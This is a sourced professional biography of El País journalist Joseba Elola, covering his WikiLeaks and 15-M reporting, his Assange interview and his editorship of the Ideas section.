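# Joseba Elola: a professional biography of the El País journalist

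## Training and reporting for the Sunday edition, to 2015

Joseba Elola is a Spanish journalist at El País, where he has run Ideas, the paper's section on contemporary thought, trends and debates, since 2018. Before that he wrote features on culture, philosophy and technology, and from 2006 to 2015 he was a reporter for the paper's Sunday edition. In those nine years he covered WikiLeaks' release of US diplomatic messages in 2010, in which he also had a part behind the scenes, and the protest movement that filled Spanish squares in May 2011. Both stories reached well beyond Spain. This outline of his career comes from *Joseba Elola*, a one-paragraph profile on Georgetown University's Global Dialogues site.

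El País is a daily newspaper that began publication in Madrid in 1976 and belongs to the Prisa group. Elola's work for its Sunday edition included long reports and interviews. The newspaper also has a weekly magazine, El País Semanal, and a section called Ideas, whose editor-in-chief is responsible only for that section. Javier Moreno was editor of the whole newspaper (*director* in Spanish) in 2010.

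The sources consulted do not say where Elola studied or what work he did before 2006. For the years that follow, Georgetown University lists interviews, long reads and features, and highlights his coverage of WikiLeaks and the protests. Three bylined pieces show how he worked, though only from 2010 to 2012: an interview with the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange in December 2010, an account of a week spent among the protesters in May 2011, and a return to the movement a year later. He also had some readers in English. Common Dreams, a US news site, has an author page that describes him as a staff writer for El País, but the sources do not show which of his articles the site carried.

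### WikiLeaks and the State Department cables

WikiLeaks, which Assange founded to publish leaked documents, became front-page news in 2010, when it released US military records from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Georgetown University credits Elola with covering "the first WikiLeaks disclosures", presumably these records, though its profile of him is the only source for this.

Elola described what came next at a round table on WikiLeaks at the #media140 conference. The trade site Journalism.co.uk reported the talk, and the report survives in the site's *Tag Archives*. Elola had asked Assange for an interview and waited about three months before they met. At the end of the conversation, he asked whether Assange had anything on Spain. He then suggested bringing a Spanish news organisation into the launch and giving the documents to El País, which would help. Assange said he would think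 about it. Elola returned to Madrid excited, and "then quite an ordeal began". Three weeks later, Assange emailed the newsroom to ask for the telephone number of the paper's *director*.

In *Why EL PAÍS chose to publish the leaks*, an essay for his own paper on 23 December 2010, Moreno (2010) recalled that Assange rang his mobile on a Friday afternoon in November. Moreno was at Rome airport, where the Italian police were going through his luggage, and he could barely hear the caller. The conversation was short, but he understood that Assange was willing to give El País about 250,000 messages between the US State Department and its embassies. They spoke at much greater length two days later, and Moreno began to see how large the undertaking was.

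El País joined The Guardian, The New York Times, Le Monde and Der Spiegel, and the five newspapers began publishing the cables on 28 November 2010. Moreno dated the call to late November, but it probably took place no later than Friday 19 November, since the second conversation came two days after the first and talks with the other newspapers followed. If Assange's email arrived shortly before the call, Elola met him around the end of October. Elola gave neither a date nor a place for the meeting.

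Moreno said his own conversations with Assange covered the publication timetable and ways to protect people the cables might endanger. Assange asked for no money. Two senior journalists from the paper also met Assange in Switzerland several times, but Moreno did not name them or say when they went.

Elola had asked about Spain, and the cables showed the US embassy in Madrid working to shut down three investigations by Spain's High Court: into torture at Guantánamo, into the CIA's kidnapping of suspected Islamic militants, and into the killing of a Spanish cameraman by US troops in Iraq in 2003. The embassy had also pressed Spanish banks and companies to stop their legal trade with Iran. Moreno told The Guardian that the cables were the biggest story of his five years as editor and, in their impact abroad, probably the biggest the newspaper had ever been involved with.

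Georgetown University calls Elola "instrumental" in ensuring that El País published the cables, but Moreno never mentions him in an essay of several thousand words. This omission is weak evidence against Elola's role. Moreno was defending the decision to publish against governments and against colleagues in the Spanish media who thought the cables revealed nothing new, and he named no one else on his staff either. He also began his account with Assange's phone call, while Elola's ends just before it, with Assange asking for a number to call. The two accounts are consistent, and Elola's explains how Assange came to call Moreno, which Moreno left out.

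The claim that the email led to the call is still an inference. Neither Moreno nor Assange has said so outright, and neither says in his account of 2010 who made the first approach, which would settle the matter. Elola is the only witness to the pitch who has described it, and Georgetown University cites no source for its wording. Assange may have wanted a Spanish-language partner anyway. He may also have had other contacts at the paper, since the meetings in Switzerland could have taken place before or after the call.

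Calling Elola "instrumental" seems fair if it means that he asked for the documents and put his editor in touch with Assange. It is too strong if it suggests that he negotiated the terms or decided to publish, which Moreno credits to the editor and those who dealt with Assange afterwards. Elola described his part to Journalism.co.uk as "a little role". He may have been playing it down, but he was speaking to journalists, who would have been glad to hear a bigger claim.

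He was certainly close to the story once the cables were out. On 20 December 2010, within a month of the first cables, El País published his interview with Assange, the first since Assange's release from Wandsworth prison in London. Assange was on bail while Sweden pursued him over alleged sexual offences, and was staying at the country house of a supporter, Vaughan Smith. In *I get death threats constantly. So do my lawyer and my children*, datelined Norwich, Elola (2010) describes Assange drinking tea in Smith's kitchen, with snow outside, and talking "as always, in a murmur". The words "as always" are a small sign that the two had met before.

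The piece mixes description with question and answer, and opens with the story of a broken tooth. Assange broke it on a piece of metal in a prison lunch of rice and beans. He wrapped the tooth in paper and left his cell for an hour, and when he came back it was gone. Elola asked why anyone would steal it. Assange supposed that somebody wanted to leave no evidence, and joked that it would soon turn up on eBay. The prison had moved him three times, the last time into isolation, because staff feared an attack on him. He made only four personal phone calls during his stay. He said one officer had passed him a note naming Martin Luther King and Assange as his only two heroes.

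Elola noticed that Assange changed when the tape recorder went on. He writes that Assange takes a breath and "adopts his role" as a man fighting for freedom of expression, a sceptical touch in an otherwise friendly piece. Elola put to him a long reconstruction of the Swedish case that The Guardian had just published, based on police material. Assange denied ever having had non-consensual sex and spoke of a smear campaign. When Elola asked who was behind it, Assange said that no chain of command ran from Hillary Clinton down to a Guardian reporter, but that people guess what the powerful want and act on the guess, out of careerism, friendship or fear.

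The interview is thin evidence about the prison or the Swedish case because Elola quoted only Assange. Its headline was not new either, since Assange had already described threats against his lawyers and children in another El País interview, published on 5 December, according to WL Central's summary, *2010-12-05 El País* (2010). WL Central does not name the interviewer, so that earlier piece cannot be attributed to Elola. The Norwich interview added Assange's account of prison and access to him four days after he walked out of court.

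### The 15-M movement

On Sunday 15 May 2011, a week before local and regional elections, more than 80,000 people marched in cities across Spain against the political parties and the banks. Some of the Madrid marchers stayed the night in the Puerta del Sol, the city's central square, and the camp they started became the best-known image of the 15-M movement. Elola spent the week there, and his report came out the following Sunday, election day. *El 15-M sacude el sistema* ("15-M shakes the system"; Elola, 2011) first recounts how a few people organised the march, then gives a diary of the square.

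The history begins in December 2010 with Fabio Gándara, a 26-year-old lawyer, two friends and a Facebook group. They were watching the protests in the Arab world and events in Iceland, where citizens had pushed for constitutional reform and the prosecution of those responsible for the financial crisis. Some members wanted to call a demonstration at once, but Gándara's side argued for three months of preparation and won. In January the group opened itself to other organisations. It later adopted the slogan *Democracia Real Ya* ("Real Democracy Now"), which became the platform's name, and added that citizens are not goods in the hands of politicians and bankers. Members first met in person in Madrid that spring, which Gándara remembered as strange. A spokesman for an allied group of indebted homeowners said the platform was started by 18 or 20 nobodies with a budget of 1,000 euros.

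The part of Elola's report that has lasted best separates what had been planned from what had not, at a time when many people in Spain thought the protest was spontaneous. The march of 15 May had taken months of work, but the camp was the idea of about 35 people in their twenties and thirties who decided in the small hours to sleep in the square. They started writing a manifesto at four in the morning and approved it at an assembly at eight. *Democracia Real Ya* then left the square to them.

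Elola recorded the size of the crowd in his diary. On Monday evening about a hundred people were sitting on the ground for the assembly, and by nightfall there were 400. The police cleared the camp before dawn. At eight on Tuesday, the same hour he had counted the crowd the day before, 6,000 people turned up, and he made that evening, the "magic Tuesday", the turning point of the piece. On Wednesday the provincial electoral board banned the gatherings, but hundreds stayed in heavy rain under sagging blue tarpaulins. By Friday groups in 166 cities around the world were calling protests. At midnight, as the official day of reflection before the vote began, more than 25,000 people in the square, many with tape over their mouths, held a minute of silence that Elola noted did not last a full minute.

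He was good at reporting small details. Each of the camp's committees had a lamp post. Local bars sent over their leftovers, and a restaurant owner brought pots of bean stew. By Saturday the campers had 200 lawyers on their list, 15 nurses, seven solar panels and 15 computers. Paco López, a 47-year-old marble worker and actor living on 426 euros a month in unemployment benefit, came to spend the night with a bag containing a book, two bottles of water, a green mat and a blue airline-style cushion.

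The article is also partisan, or at least enamoured. Elola wrote of a dream come true and predicted that 15 May would pass into history. He attributed to the campers the accusation that officers had kicked, punched and clubbed them during the clearance, but included no reply from the police. A candidate of the conservative Partido Popular appears only as a man addressing some fifteen people from a tent across the square. The one outside expert, the sociologist Miguel Martínez of the Complutense University in Madrid, explained why the anger had to be expressed. Nobody in the article argues that the protesters were wrong. It describes the square very well but gives readers little help in judging the protesters' demands, which ranged from a tax on capital movements to the repeal of the immigration law.

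A year later, Elola (2012) returned in a cooler tone to see what remained of the movement, in a report of 5 May 2012 that the Brazilian site of the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos republished in Portuguese. It probably ran in the Sunday paper of 6 May, since Green Left's *Spain's Indignados one year on* quotes the housing activist Ada Colau from El País of that date in words that match his article. Elola argued that the movement had shifted away from media attention and into the neighbourhoods. His most detailed example was an assembly in San Blas, a district of Madrid, where about forty people met to set up a time bank, a scheme for trading services without money. Israel, a computer technician, needed his curtains altered, and Flori, a 56-year-old former seamstress, needed her computer repaired, so they agreed on the spot to trade. Such exchanges grew into a cooperative that included three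 plumbers, two electricians and eight teachers and planned its own currency, the *blasón*.

Elola gave more weight to the campaign against evictions. The Platform of People Affected by Mortgages, for which Colau spoke, existed before 15 May 2011, and in its early days it had to hire buses to bring enough supporters to an eviction. By the spring of 2012 it had stopped more than 250 evictions, over 180 of them with the movement's help. These figures support a narrower claim than the article's general enthusiasm suggests, namely that 15-M brought large numbers of people to a cause others had started and had a measurable effect there. In parliament, Martínez could point to only one result, the admission of a citizens' bill that would let borrowers settle a mortgage by handing over the property.

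This time Elola also covered the quarrels. On 22 April a faction led by Gándara, the lawyer at the centre of the 2011 report, had turned itself into a formal association, and the people running most of the platform's Twitter accounts elsewhere in Spain rebelled. Critics told Elola that only two of the organisation's 29 local groups backed the move. Most of the people he consulted disapproved of it and accused Gándara of making the movement about himself. Elola included Gándara's reply that he would support the association but not lead it.

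## Technology features and the editorship of Ideas, since 2015

In 2015 Elola stopped reporting for the Sunday edition, and for the next three years he wrote interviews and features for Ideas and El País Semanal. Georgetown University says his technology pieces were about "the impact of new technologies on our way of life", but neither it nor any other source consulted names any of them.

There is also no statement from Elola about why he took up technology. His earlier work may have led him to it. He had covered WikiLeaks, a story about what the internet had done to official secrecy, and the 15-M march, which had grown out of a Facebook group. That experience would have made him a natural choice for features on digital life. This is an inference, and an editor's request would explain the change just as well.

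Elola probably kept many of the same readers. The University of Salamanca press office's record of a clipping from Ideas of 14 February 2016 (González Iglesias, 2016) describes the section as a Sunday weekly with a print run of 297,445 copies, a circulation of 238,559 and almost two million readers. Those figures are presumably for the whole Sunday newspaper, which would mean that his features for Ideas went out with the same Sunday paper as his earlier reports.

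He became editor-in-chief of Ideas in 2018. The sources consulted do not give his job title in Spanish, name his predecessor or describe his duties.

Elola was still conducting interviews himself six years into the job. In July 2024 he interviewed the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, whose website lists the piece under 14 July. *El ser humano contemporáneo solo se refugia del futuro con actitudes frívolas* (Elola, 2024) translates roughly as "Contemporary human beings take refuge from the future only in frivolous attitudes". The quotation marks around the headline indicate that the opinion is Sloterdijk's, not Elola's. It is unclear from the headline whether they discussed technology. 14 July 2024 was a Sunday, the day Ideas came out in 2016, so the interview may have run in Elola's own section.

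Elola's work on AI is harder to identify. El País published several long interviews on the subject in 2026, and the four below are by his colleagues, though a reader could easily credit them to him as the editor of Ideas. Verdú (2026), in *Eric Sadin*, interviewed the French philosopher, who believes AI is a catastrophe that should have been banned. Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, interviewed the Nobel laureate, who put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 1%. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Carmody Grey, the philosopher who said no to Anthropic*, talked to the British academic, who had turned down an offer to collaborate with the AI company. Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, spoke in Lisbon to the historian, who warned that AI could become "a great manipulative psychopath".

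The newspaper's English edition filed these pieces under science, culture and technology. Elola could still have helped commission one of them, or one could have run in Ideas in Spanish, but there is no evidence of either. The sources consulted include no AI interview under his byline, though he may have published some in Spanish, since the four interviews all come from the English edition. There is therefore no basis for attributing any view on AI to him.

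His most recent documented public appearance was at the Georgetown Global Dialogues in Barcelona on 4 November 2025. Georgetown University began this series of meetings in Washington in April 2024 and took it to Rome in June 2025. One of its aims is to give thinkers from the Global South more room in debates that Americans and Europeans dominate, including those on climate change, inequality and AI.

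The programme for Georgetown University's *Calling out Cruelty* describes Elola's session as a discussion of the admiration for brute force in both democratic and autocratic governments, how people have come to tolerate cruelty, and what might encourage love and compassion instead. The session was not about technology. The other speakers included Verónica Gago, a professor of social sciences at two Argentine universities. The programme does not specify whether Elola moderated or spoke as a panellist, and the sources consulted do not record what he said.

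The programme and his Georgetown profile, which has the same date, both describe him as editor-in-chief of Ideas. They are the latest evidence that he holds the post, and the sources consulted contain nothing from 2026 about his position. Both pages come from one host and probably draw on the same information, so they count as a single confirmation.
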